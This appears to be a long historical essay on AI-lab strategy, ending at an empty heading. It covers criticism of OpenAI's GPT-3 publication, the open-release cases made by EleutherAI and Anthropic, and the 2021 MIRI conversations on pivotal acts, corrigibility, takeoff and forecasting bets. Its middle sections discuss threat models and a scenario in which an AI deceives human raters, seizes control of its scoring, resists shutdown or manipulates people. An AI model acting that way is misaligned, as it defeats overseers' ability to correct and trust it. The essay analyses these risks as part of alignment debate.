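In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and spoiled an early spirit of cooperation in the field. That October, people on LessWrong debated whether this was fair and whether to have such discussions in public.

One participant argued that by publishing the scaling laws and GPT-3, OpenAI had shown other organizations a route to very powerful AI and a way to make money along the way. The participant expected this to bring in more investment and more competitors. Safety researchers would then have less time to solve alignment, and more developers would have to agree before anyone could slow down.

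The same participant thought OpenAI had made coordination harder just by becoming a second leading lab, much as Ben Hoffman had argued in 2017. OpenAI had also encouraged people to expect researchers to share their methods and models, and to disapprove of those who didn't. If that attitude lasted until somebody was close to AGI, a lab that wanted to be careful would face pressure to publish from its own staff and from outsiders.

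This critic conceded that other strong labs would probably have appeared anyway and that others would have discovered the scaling laws eventually. The critic wasn't certain that open models were harmful, and thought the outcome would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Elon Musk had then founded DeepMind. But the critic still argued that OpenAI had made these things happen sooner.

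Another participant asked which safety measures the labs had skipped because of the race. The critic answered with the harms just described and did not name a skipped measure, which was a gap in the case as it stood in 2021. But the critic was mostly worried about the last years before AGI, when a lab might need to stop and test. A habit of racing could cause harm then even if it had caused little so far.

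*Just pivot to AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that while the scaling hypothesis was still something of a secret, it was very risky and unethical to do anything that might convince more people of it. That would apply to enthusiastic essays about GPT-3 as well as to OpenAI's papers, so some of the blame might also belong to people outside OpenAI. The post acknowledged that people might have thought the secret was already obvious, or expected OpenAI to reveal it anyway.

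### How much sooner?

In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), Ben Cottier, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, estimated that GPT-3 appeared 11 months before experts would have expected a model like it, with a 90% range of 5 to 17 months. The figure is a weighted average of three very different estimates. The average trend in computing power for AI models pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3, and Cottier gave this estimate a weight of 30%. A version that allowed for unusually expensive models pointed to July 2020, only two months after GPT-3, and he weighted it at 50%. A researcher's offhand remark suggested about a year, and he gave it the remaining 20%. The three estimates differ so much that the true figure could easily lie outside the stated range.

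Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 sped up large language model work at both DeepMind and Google by about six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell whether they had reacted to inside knowledge, the paper or the later publicity. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that the Gopher team began scaling up soon after he arrived, partly to use language models for alignment research. Irving said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

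DeepMind had therefore started before it could read OpenAI's papers. It finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. But the critics were right about what other labs had lacked, and OpenAI's papers supplied it. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, and mainly lacked the insight that such models were useful and that scaling improved them predictably.

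Six months could matter to alignment, a small field that critics thought needed every year it could get. But losing six months is much less serious than ruining humanity's chances of survival. To make the stronger claim, a critic has to argue that the race kept compounding, with each lab's progress speeding up the next lab's. That is plausible, but Cottier's estimates cover a single model and neither support it nor rule it out.

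### Replies to the charge

Some people on LessWrong thought the AI race was already out of control before GPT-3 and that nobody could list all the competitors. One asked whether GPT-3 had done more to escalate the race than DeepMind's AlphaGo had in 2016. Another thought cooperation was unlikely with or without OpenAI, because AI was cheaper to develop than nuclear weapons, advanced faster and offered a larger strategic advantage.

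If progress was coming anyway, it might be better for it to happen early and in public. One participant pointed out that DeepMind had far more resources than OpenAI. If DeepMind had been first to discover what large language models could do, it could have reached AGI more quickly, leaving everyone less time to prepare. The general version of this argument is about what people in the field call an overhang, where labs hold back while computers get cheaper and whoever finally goes ahead can make a sudden leap.

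Training costs did fall fast. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, and Rethink Priorities put the cost of the model's final training run at $1.7 million, about a seventh of its estimate for GPT-3. A lab that had waited those two years could have bought roughly seven times as much computing for the same money. By Kaplan's formula for computing power, which has an exponent of 0.05, that would have cut its model's loss by another 9% in a single step. But part of the saving came from software and methods that other labs had published since GPT-3. If every lab had waited, both the saving and the drop in loss would have been smaller.

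Critics also replied that the overhang is dangerous only if someone reckless is waiting to exploit it, and that a lab can use this imagined rival to excuse its own haste. Using up time now is worthwhile only if it gains time later, when time matters more, and if early progress warns the people who might slow things down more than it encourages those who want to catch up. GPT-3 seems to have encouraged more than it warned, at least at first, because the labs responded by building larger models. A main subject of Yudkowsky's debate with Paul Christiano the following month was how abrupt the later stages would be.

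One participant answered the accusation about openness differently, comparing AI to nuclear arms control, where Russia and the United States inspected each other's arsenals because neither would disarm without knowing what the other had. Similarly, a lab whose rivals publish everything knows it can't fall far behind, so it can spend time on alignment. The critic replied that leading labs could share information with each other near the end without giving it to the whole world. That is sensible, but as the first participant had said, competitors who have never shared anything are unlikely to start when they are close to winning.

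### EleutherAI's case for releasing large models

Connor Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2 in 2019 to support a norm of caution. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI as an online chat group for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open, according to EleutherAI. In a statement for EleutherAI that Senator Chuck Schumer's office published, Biderman said the group's founders felt that OpenAI had held back research by not releasing GPT-3.

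EleutherAI took AI risk seriously and argued for releasing a large language model partly on safety grounds. In *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021), it argued that some important safety research requires a large trained model. Researchers studying what happens inside a network need its weights, which a paid service doesn't provide. Some abilities worth studying, such as learning from a few examples, only become noticeable in large models. Since GPT-3 already existed and had not taken over the world, EleutherAI was confident that models of that size were not catastrophically dangerous. It said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

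EleutherAI agreed with OpenAI's critics that GPT-3 had done harm, but thought more than 99% of it was done "the moment the paper was published". The group argued that any organization with enough money could then build a similar model, as several already had, and that withholding another copy would mostly hinder academics. It considered troll farms and recommendation algorithms far more serious problems than fake text. It also thought companies could charge for access to their models and present this as a contribution to safety, at almost no cost to themselves. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* quoted Leahy as saying that convincing machine-made content would keep getting cheaper whether or not his group released anything.

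EleutherAI also reasoned that if a few volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could, but its own record counts against this. It released several useful models, but the largest, GPT-NeoX-20B of February 2022, was about a ninth the size of GPT-3, even though the cloud company CoreWeave had provided the computing for free. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3, nobody had publicly built a comparable model without the involvement of a company that did AI research and had more than $10 million. The need for money and expertise was keeping many people from building models of this size, including some who might have misused them.

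The same evidence makes EleutherAI look less harmful. Its models were well behind the best, so the leading labs learned little from them. In *Publication decisions for large language models*, Cottier was 90% confident that the training code released by EleutherAI and similar projects would speed up the top developers' future models by no more than a month. Meta did benefit from EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile, part of which it used to train OPT-175B. On balance, the case for releasing these models was good, but it depended on their being behind the frontier and would not justify publishing a frontier model.

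### Anthropic's case for building them

Anthropic also believed that safety researchers needed large models, but it planned to build its own and did not promise to give them away. When it announced its first funding round in May 2021, Anthropic listed GPT-3 and the scaling laws among its team's earlier work. It intended to spend the money on research that needed a lot of computing power, and to focus on research before any products. It also planned to find better ways to use human feedback in training large models.

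This was a reasonable plan for studying problems that appear only in large systems. If small models can't learn from a few examples, researchers can't use them to study what goes wrong in models that can. The plan also kept people who cared about safety close to the frontier, where they could test their methods on systems like those that might one day be dangerous.

Dario Amodei, who had guided the work on scaling laws at OpenAI, now led a new competitor, Anthropic. If a second leading lab had made coordination harder, a third would make it harder still. Amodei wanted research that would let the company build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them, not only study models that others had built. A critic could accept that safety researchers need large models and still ask why they had to work at a company trying to make those models more capable.

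Anthropic's early results don't settle whether safety research needs frontier models. When it raised its second funding round in 2022, Anthropic reported that it had made progress in reverse engineering the behavior of small language models but had only begun to explain how large ones pick up patterns. Some of its most basic safety research evidently didn't need a frontier model. Its work on making models helpful and harmless more plausibly did, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests isn't useful if the model is too weak to carry them out.

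### GPT-3 as a paid service

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper but not the weights. From the summer of 2020 it offered access through an API, a service in which customers send text to OpenAI's computers and pay for the replies. OpenAI could watch for misuse and cut customers off, which gave it far more control than it had over GPT-2 once that model's weights were public. The API also gave OpenAI, which now had investors, an obvious way to earn money.

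One person on LessWrong complained that OpenAI's restrictions had driven players of the text adventure game AI Dungeon to alternatives that used EleutherAI's GPT-J, which they could run on their own machines.

OpenAI also tried to limit excitement about the GPT-3 paper. An OpenAI staff member interviewed for Toby Shevlane's thesis, *The artefacts of intelligence*, said the company had delayed it. "That was one of the things we could do for AGI stuff," the staff member said, adding that a delay of months "doesn't really count". Cottier, who quotes the interview, guessed that OpenAI had finished training the model in October 2019 and could have published four months sooner. According to Shevlane, the paper also avoided hype and discussed the model's weaknesses.

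OpenAI had kept GPT-3's weights from imitators, but the API then undid much of the effect. Its customers showed publicly what the model could do, which gave imitators a reason to build their own. Interest in GPT-3 took off when people with access began posting examples of its output on Twitter, rather than when the paper came out. Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor speeding up similar models.

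Other labs were at least as reluctant to share their models. DeepMind kept Gopher private and, by Cottier's estimate, published the paper nine months later than it could have, partly to delay wide access to such a powerful model. Google did not release LaMDA. Iulia Turc, formerly of Google Research, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason and that managers were genuinely worried about misuse. AI21 Labs and the Chinese company Inspur copied OpenAI in offering access through an API. Meta, by contrast, gave approved researchers the weights of OPT-175B and criticized the restrictions on other large models. *Publication decisions for large language models* describes this push for openness as a reaction to the labs that had restricted access.

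### Did any objection slow scaling?

The delay to the GPT-3 paper is the best candidate for an OpenAI decision influenced by outside criticism. Shevlane linked it to a common complaint among people worried about AGI, that OpenAI was doing too much to advance capabilities, and the staff member confirmed that concern about AGI was a reason. The delay held back the information that rivals were missing. But many people at OpenAI had such worries themselves, and nobody has identified an outside critic who persuaded them.

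Rethink Priorities estimated that if OpenAI had never published the GPT-3 and scaling papers, it would have taken about six months (range 1 to 18) for anyone else to make either discovery. On that estimate, a four-month delay was a substantial part of what secrecy could have achieved. The person who said the delay didn't count was perhaps too modest, unless AGI was so far away that a few months made no difference.

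There is no good evidence, however, that outside objections made any lab train smaller models. OpenAI had already built GPT-3 when it decided to delay the paper. DeepMind's next large model was bigger than GPT-3, and Nvidia and Microsoft's was nearly twice the size of DeepMind's. The main constraint on developers was the cost of computing power, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models.

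In 2021 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum listed ways that people frightened of OpenAI might put pressure on it, such as withdrawing funding, no longer recommending its jobs outside safety, organizing Microsoft's employees against supplying it with computers, or persuading other labs not to hire people who stayed. The writer asked why people who claimed to be so worried weren't trying these things, but wasn't proposing any of them. Irving, who had left OpenAI for DeepMind, replied that people with inside experience and a bad impression felt constrained in what they could say publicly.

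The rapid growth in parameter counts seemed likely to pause in 2022, for a reason unrelated to the critics. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen predicted that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would be the largest model of its type, because Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that labs were wasting computing power on size. Labs could get better results by training smaller models on more text. Rethink Priorities estimated that this approach made a model as good as GPT-3 about three times cheaper to train.

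## The 2021 MIRI conversations on lab plans

In 2021 MIRI invited several people who disagreed with it, including researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, to argue in chatrooms about whether anyone could build AGI safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected everyone to die if the labs stayed on their current course, made most of MIRI's case. The conversations ran from early September to late November, according to MIRI's index of the series, and MIRI published them between November 2021 and March 2022.

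Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted the logs in order as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. MIRI edited them very little, so they are long and untidy. It corrected typos, reworded a few confusing sentences, moved some messages and withheld the names of people who did not want to be cited. In a note on the first log, a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky asked readers not to call anything in it his main argument, because he had chosen his points to suit the person he was answering.

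| Participant | Work in late 2021 | Tie to a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Rob Bensinger | MIRI | None |
| Richard Ngo | OpenAI | Employee; had also worked at DeepMind |
| Rohin Shah | DeepMind | Employee |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded | Left OpenAI earlier that year |
| Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy | None |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | On OpenAI's board until 2021 |
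| Carl Shulman | Future of Humanity Institute | None |
| Jaan Tallinn | Investor and donor | Led Anthropic's first funding round |

Beth Barnes, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, also made a few comments. The lab employees did not speak for their employers. In a log by Christiano and Yudkowsky, Shah guessed at why DeepMind had passed over a technique, and noted that he was speculating without his "DM hat on".

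### The September chat on "AGI interventions"

At the beginning of September, Yudkowsky also took questions from a group of invitees who were anonymous even to him. MIRI published this chat shortly before the main series. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for what he called a miracle, meaning that his picture of the problem was wrong in some way, and could prepare to take advantage of it. When Ngo later pressed him in their second log for the chance that such a miracle would save everyone, they got no more precise than "less" than 10%. Yudkowsky added that the chance was so low largely because nobody seemed ready to take advantage of a miracle.

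He expected DeepMind to build AGI first. If nobody stole the code immediately, another lab would build it about a year later, and if that lab was Anthropic, he could imagine it also choosing not to run its system at full power. But within about two years the technology would reach Facebook's AI lab, hobbyists and intelligence agencies, and one of them would increase its power until it killed everyone. If so, a careful lab would only delay the disaster unless it used the extra time to prevent it.

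Yudkowsky therefore thought of the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers were using up. They used more of it with each step they took along this scale:

1. a result that stays quietly inside the lab
2. an announced and demonstrated result
3. a paper describing how to get the result
4. the code
5. the trained model

Each step on Yudkowsky's scale gives competitors more help and earns the researcher more prestige, which leads to a better salary. Nick Bostrom had already distinguished several kinds of openness, but Yudkowsky's scale adds researchers' private incentives. It also treats a demonstration alone as harmful. The history of GPT-3 supports him on this, since other labs had mainly lacked the knowledge that such a model was worth building.

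He did not expect people to act against their incentives, so he wanted labs to change those incentives. He thought DeepMind, in particular, should let researchers form small groups whose work would stay secret even from the rest of the company. The groups might report only to Demis Hassabis, and their members would still get promotions and computing power. He wanted the groups to be small because he expected an idea to leak if 150 employees, and every system administrator with access to the code, knew it. He also wanted them to start early. In his view, a lab that began keeping secrets only when AGI was obviously close would already have published nearly everything a rival needed, and the rival could finish the work in three months.

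One of the anonymous participants thought this sounded feasible at DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI or a new organization. It would take perhaps five trustworthy people who knew machine learning, plus money for computers, and the participant believed that DeepMind and OpenAI were already not publishing everything. Yudkowsky did not discuss the risk that a group hiding its work from colleagues loses the people most likely to notice when it is deceiving itself. Bostrom had warned that developers deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability. Yudkowsky wanted members whom he or somebody else had vetted, but that leaves open who would catch the group's mistakes.

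Yudkowsky was harshest about OpenAI. He said the idea of "open AI" still sounded to him like the worst possible strategy, and that many of the people who understood this had left the company. He would think again if OpenAI renamed itself "ClosedAI" and fired everyone who believed in its original mission. He was kinder about Anthropic, where several of those people had gone, but not very hopeful. It looked to him like a "package deal", in which he could not pick five employees and work with them apart from the rest, and he doubted that it had much interest in anything besides making the same sort of network larger. He thought Chris Olah, who was leading Anthropic's work on understanding what happens inside neural networks, was one of the few people doing work on a path to anything important, but that Olah would get far too little done far too late.

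Another participant asked whether it was hopeless to make the public so afraid of this research that every project became difficult. Yudkowsky asked what purpose the delay would serve "if we all die at the end". He added that a frightened public might obstruct the one project that could use an alignment breakthrough, or that officials might conclude their own country had to build AGI first. The participant pointed out that public dislike of human genetic engineering had probably slowed it by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that this reaction had blocked good uses along with bad ones and driven the science abroad. He did not want to dismiss the whole strategy. MIRI later turned to public campaigning.

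His question about the purpose of a delay also applies to his own proposal, since secrecy inside DeepMind would also mostly gain time. His stronger objection was about side effects. A lab can stop publishing without provoking a government, and can start again if secrecy turns out to be a mistake, but it is hard to calm a public that has been taught to panic.

### Why a careful lab would have to act

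The main series began with the question of what a lab should do once it had AGI. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, in the best case, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few groups had AGI and could agree not to push it too far. During that time, somebody would have to perform what he called a pivotal act, an action that stopped everyone else from building a fatal version. He argued that no human could do this unaided, or people would already be doing it, so the lab would have to align its AGI well enough to get its help.

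Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed building microscopic self-replicating machines to melt every GPU in the world. Yudkowsky used this example to convey how much power the task required, but did not intend to do it. He had in mind something easier to align but just as unacceptable to politicians.

Ngo objected that talking about pivotal acts "builds in doom by default". He expected roughly human-level AI to produce great wealth and many scientific advances first, and he thought the world would take AGI much more seriously by then. He was also more hopeful than Yudkowsky that people would coordinate to avoid using the riskiest systems, and Shah expected some coordination of that kind. Yudkowsky answered that deep cooperation between the United States and China before any disaster would surpass anything politics had ever produced, and he cited the response to Covid-19 as a reason for doubt. In the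 September chat, someone had suggested that humanity's inability to agree not to build AGI was itself a coordination problem. Yudkowsky thought that no plausible level of agreement would be enough, so the remaining problem was technical.

Much of this first step is a political forecast. If governments could keep the necessary computers away from reckless developers for a few decades, nobody would need a machine that can melt GPUs, and a lab could hope to survive with a much weaker and safer system. Yudkowsky had good historical reasons for pessimism, but they were different in kind from his reasons for his claims about how minds work, so a reader can reject one set and accept the other.

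### Why useful systems might be dangerous ones

Next, Yudkowsky argued that any AI able to perform such an act would have to be good at searching for plans that work. It would consider possible actions, predict their results, look for obstacles and find ways around them. He called this consequentialism, meaning a way of choosing actions rather than the ethical theory. He thought it was dangerous by default, because people who try to switch a system off are also obstacles to its plan.

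In a passage that MIRI quotes in its index, Soares explained the difficulty using the analogy of a laser that has to hit a small, distant target. A good plan refocuses the beam if there is fog, which represents people shutting the AI down, and redirects it if there are mirrors, which represent people changing its goal. Developers want a plan that corrects for every disturbance except the ones they cause themselves, which Soares considered a very unnatural request.

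Ngo suggested that AI might become much better than people at understanding the world while remaining much worse at pursuing goals in it. Humans evolved by surviving in a harsh environment and competing for power, but developers could train a system to answer questions or prove theorems. GPT-3 could already do some reasoning without having much in the way of goals. Ngo also imagined an AI scientist that works very well for a few days but forgets what it is doing after a week or a month, because nobody trained it to work for longer. Such systems might help researchers solve alignment before anyone built a dangerous one.

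Yudkowsky expected an AI that learned to do science very well to be close to one that could manipulate people, because both tasks use the same general skills. He compared building an AI with only the first ability to building a machine that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Training the machine to drive red cars also teaches it to drive blue ones, whether the developers want that or not.

Yudkowsky conceded more to Ngo about mathematics. If aliens would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, he thought people might save the world with a fairly shallow AI that had memorized huge numbers of proof patterns. But proving theorems does not stop a rival lab. He said alignment research was much less like proving theorems, for reasons that apply to most science. People have to judge the answers themselves,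 the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment is a kind of planning. He accepted that limiting an AI's memory or attention was a sensible precaution, but kept asking how anyone would use the limited AI to save the world.

A related proposal was to have the AI write plans and let people carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this helped very little, because people could not check a plan powerful enough to matter. For example, nobody can look at a DNA sequence and see everything the resulting protein will do. He made the same objection in September to "scalable oversight", in which people use AI assistants to check the work of other AI systems. He had seen no convincing account of how outputs that people can understand would combine into a very powerful output that they can't understand but can trust.

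Shah answered in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* that these measures do not have to work forever. An AI that only states plans would have to slip a fatal one past the people carrying it out, which takes more intelligence than acting directly. Each such precaution raises the level of intelligence at which a badly aligned system becomes lethal. Shah thought there was a real chance that these precautions would raise that level as far as people needed.

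Yudkowsky complained that optimists never described what their safe, helpful AI would do, so Shah gave him three examples. One AI could study a neural network and give its parts names that people understand. Another could rewrite the network as readable computer code. A third could search for situations in which a system would behave badly, so that its developers could train it not to. Yudkowsky had thought of similar things and wanted to try them. But he expected better transparency to provide only "stronger evidence that our systems are planning to kill us", with no way to make them stop. Shah pointed out that his third example does change the system, though he expected Yudkowsky to call it a trick.

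Christiano expected useful help in time for a different reason. He thought AGI would be "mediocre before it is great", and that even mediocre AGI would be enormously valuable for speeding up research. His main concern was therefore the length of time between AI starting to do researchers' work for them and a takeover, which he expected to be years. Yudkowsky thought the world would have ended or be about to end by the time machines could replace the people who design better robots.

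This was the most important disagreement for the labs, because they all planned, in one way or another, to use current models to make later ones safe. Ngo and Shah's position depended on AI becoming helpful before it became lethal. Yudkowsky's analogies are good reasons to expect the ability to help and the ability to kill to be related, but they are little guide to how far apart the two will arrive, and nobody in the conversations had a way to measure that.

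### Will training on weak systems carry over?

The last part of Yudkowsky's argument was about the method the labs actually used, training a system on human judgments of its behavior. Shah gave a simple example in which an AI replies to messages on the internet, people rate the replies, and the developers adjust the system to get better ratings. The AI isn't yet clever enough to fool the raters or do much harm, so the training is safe. The hope is that it will keep behaving well when it becomes powerful.

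Yudkowsky called these tasks "weak-safe" and expected the system's good behavior on them not to carry over to new and dangerous tasks. He predicted that its skill at getting results would carry over, because one simple pattern of reasoning is useful almost everywhere. He thought its willingness to accept correction, which he called corrigibility, would not, because it goes against that pattern. MIRI had tried for years to find a consistent set of goals that would let people shut an AI down without giving it a reason to prevent or provoke the shutdown, and Soares said they had failed.

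Developers also can't fix the problem by training on the dangerous tasks themselves. They could not ask an AI to design a billion microscopic machines, label the ones that killed everyone as bad, and adjust the system accordingly, because the first lethal design would kill the people doing the labeling.

Shah accepted that a system in this position would be far outside its training, but he did not see why it was so likely to fail. He said there was no particular reason to expect it to be safe, but no huge reason to expect it to be unsafe either, since what people want might be natural enough for the AI to learn from the easy cases. Late in the discussion, Shah and Yudkowsky reached what Shah thought was the real gap. When Shah asked why the AI would have a bad goal, he often got an explanation of how a capable AI with a bad goal would kill people, which assumes the bad goal he was asking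 about. He could list arguments for expecting bad goals, such as that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good, but he did not say that he accepted them.

Yudkowsky had run out of energy by then but later gave two answers. The first was human evolution. Natural selection shaped people only to pass on their genes, yet it produced minds that build Moon rockets without caring how many descendants this brings them. People's abilities extended much further beyond the conditions in which they evolved than their attachment to passing on their genes did.

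His second answer is that human ratings contain systematic errors, so an AI that learned perfectly what produces high ratings would learn the errors too. It would discover that deceiving a rater earns a high score, and that seizing control of the scoring works even better. Even perfect training on the ratings would therefore be fatal once the AI was strong enough to act on this.

The point about ratings is stronger than the one about evolution. Evolution is a single example, and Ngo had noted that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them pursue it directly. A system trained on human writing does at least encounter the idea of what people want. But people do make errors in judgment, and an AI that can exploit those errors has a reason to. Yudkowsky did not establish that training always produces a system that cares about the ratings themselves,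 or about something equally bad. So Shah could consistently grant that the labs' method was not guaranteed to work and still think it had a fair chance.

The two also argued about an academic proposal called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI starts out unsure what people want and learns by watching and asking them. Shah cited it to show that a very capable planner can sensibly ask questions and avoid irreversible steps. Yudkowsky replied that the AI does so only while it is uncertain, and that once it has made up its mind it stops listening, even if wrong starting assumptions led it to the wrong conclusion. Shah agreed that such a system would not let people shut it down. The exchange led Shah to separate two purposes he had treated as one, getting an AI to work out what is good and surviving the mistakes people make along the way.

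Earlier in the discussion, at Shah's request, Yudkowsky had described how a lab might fail even if it was paying attention. In his scenario, DeepMind trains a system on video games, puzzles, robots and a great deal of text. While the company debates whether to let it trade stocks, researchers keep making it more efficient, and one day it starts visibly trying to manipulate people, which causes an enormous fuss. The staff may know that this is a warning and that suppressing the behavior won't fix the underlying problem, but they don't know how to fix it, and AGI is getting easier for others to build. Shah thought the outcome depended on how worried the programmers would be. He agreed that if alignment was as hard as Yudkowsky believed, and nobody had arranged beforehand not to race, the world would be in trouble.

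### What the speed of takeoff meant for the labs

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of the autumn discussing takeoff. Christiano thought that the basic technology for AGI essentially existed already, in models such as GPT-3, and that developers would steadily scale it up over the coming decades, with growing and fairly predictable effects. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that once somebody did, it would very quickly become able to save or destroy the world. He told Ngo that he expected less than five years between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world if someone scaled it up.

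Christiano based his view on two general rules. Many people work on a problem when it is worth a lot of money, and giant jumps are rare when many people are making steady progress on it. AGI would be worth more than almost anything, so he expected a crowded field with few surprises.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI project might look unprofitable until it was almost too late for anyone to react. He compared it to human intelligence as seen by an investor who wants faster animals. For most of history, that investor would improve muscles and tendons and ignore humans, who are slow. Humans became faster than cheetahs only after they had accumulated enough intelligence to build vehicles, and by then they had already taken over the planet. Christiano replied that the analogy omits the most important customers, companies that will use half-clever AI to design better AI. He said this use would attract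 money to AI long before it could take over anything, whereas nobody was using half-clever humans to design better cheetahs.

Ngo made a similar point in October, in another log by Ngo and Yudkowsky. He argued that at every stage people will do whatever the AI can't yet do, which smooths out its effects. Yudkowsky partly agreed, but thought the result would be unambitious. He expected that companies would combine human labor with the one thing an AI did well, take the profits and stop there, and that the economy would show little effect before AGI could bypass it entirely.

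A lab's strategy depends on whether progress is gradual. If it is, the lab can learn from the systems it releases and use each generation to help align the next. If Yudkowsky is right, those systems are too weak for people to learn what matters from them.

The speed of takeoff affects the case for secrecy too. In the crowded field Christiano expects, other groups would probably soon find any idea that a small group hid, so hiding it gains little. Yudkowsky's closed groups make most sense if a few insights can put one lab a year ahead, because an unpublished result might then determine which lab has time to be careful. Labs are still under pressure in both views. Gradual progress gives them more warnings, but also more competitors who might ignore those warnings.

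### The Atari dispute

Yudkowsky and Christiano wanted to settle some of their disagreements by making predictions, but found this surprisingly difficult. Yudkowsky thought the future was mostly unpredictable, so his view implied few forecasts about the next couple of years. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI and expected to win on average.

In early November Yudkowsky suggested that a leap by a new program called EfficientZero would, "if true", refute Christiano's view of modern AI. The program had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, while DeepMind's MuZero had used 200 million. But the comparison was misleading because MuZero had not been designed to learn from so little play. Gwern Branwen estimated that the most suitable version of MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero. Christiano guessed that the field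 had improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so he did not find another fourfold gain shocking.

Karnofsky asked why the conversation had not stopped as soon as the estimate fell to four. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have, because a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software. On November 26 he told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point", meaning that events had fitted Christiano's expectations better than his own. Both men called this a small update, and the exact size of the improvement remained uncertain. The exchange does show that people who expect sudden jumps can easily read one into a striking headline.

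### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one clear bet, on whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance of a gold medal and a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any year's contest by then. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold and did not give a more precise figure.

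Both thought gold unlikely, so the bet was about how much each would gain from either result. If the AI won gold, an observer should double the odds in Yudkowsky's favor, because he had given that outcome 16% and Christiano had given it 8%. If it did not, the observer should multiply the odds in Christiano's favor by about 1.1, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano expressed these gains as one bit for Yudkowsky and about an eighth of a bit for himself.

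Before the 2025 International Math Olympiad, Christiano set out his terms for conceding in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The developers had to build the AI before the contest and could not adjust it after seeing the problems. It would have 4.5 hours for each day's problems and would get no partial credit. It could write its proofs in ordinary language, and he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

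On July 19, 2025, Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quoted Alexander Wei of OpenAI announcing that an experimental language model had achieved a gold-medal result. The model had worked through the problems in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet, and written its proofs in ordinary language. Yudkowsky had thought this result twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight and Christiano one third.

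That is a real but modest gain for Yudkowsky. Christiano thought it would be reasonable to update less, because neither of them had studied the question carefully. A commenter on Christiano's post believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a figure higher than 16%, so someone could have won the bet without sharing any of Yudkowsky's views about takeoff or alignment. Before the result, Christiano also wrote that he had first given the AI much lower odds, then raised them after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. He attributed his original error to overestimating the difficulty of a field he knew well, but he acknowledged that the speed of public progress in mathematics had also been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

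They never found a comparable bet in the other direction, on something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely. Many of his most distinctive predictions concern the period just before the end of the world, when it would be hard to collect on a bet.

### "GPT-3 doesn't scale"

Yudkowsky had not expected the kind of system that won him his bet to lead to AGI. In the September chat, a participant argued that scaling GPT up further would not kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied that AlphaZero and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, got better with more computing power. He expected AGI to look more like MuZero "precisely because GPT-3 doesn't scale."

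Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim was false when he made it, as OpenAI's scaling laws had already shown. But he meant something narrower, which he explained to Ngo a few days later. MuZero looks ahead through possible moves, and a user can get better play from the same trained program by setting it to look further. GPT-3 had no such setting and used about the same amount of computation on each word, whether the question was easy or hard. Yudkowsky thought the system that killed everyone would probably have such a setting, and so would probably not be a larger GPT-3.

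In 2024, OpenAI introduced a language model that reasons at length before answering. A commenter on Manifold noted that it could spend more time on harder problems and seemed to need no special mathematical training. The OpenAI model that won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was of this type. In a statement quoted on Redwood Research's blog, OpenAI said it was a language model doing mathematics, "not a specific formal math system", and part of the company's main push toward general intelligence.

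Yudkowsky was right that plain next-word prediction lacked something important, and he came close to predicting what happened next. In October 2021 he told Ngo that if an architecture has trouble using more computing power, people will probably invent a better version before anyone reaches general intelligence. He was wrong about the source of the improvement, which grew out of the GPT line. He had contrasted that line with DeepMind's more complicated designs and doubted that just extending it would be enough to reach human-level performance. But in the same conversation he acknowledged that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had predicted something like it.

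Christiano's record is also mixed. He was right to treat models like GPT-3 as the main path to AGI. But for the Olympiad, he mostly worried that a more traditional theorem prover would win in an easy year, and he thought a language model was very unlikely to solve the hardest combinatorics problems. Both men underrated language models in different ways, and neither forecast is much evidence about whether such models can be aligned.

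### Who changed their minds

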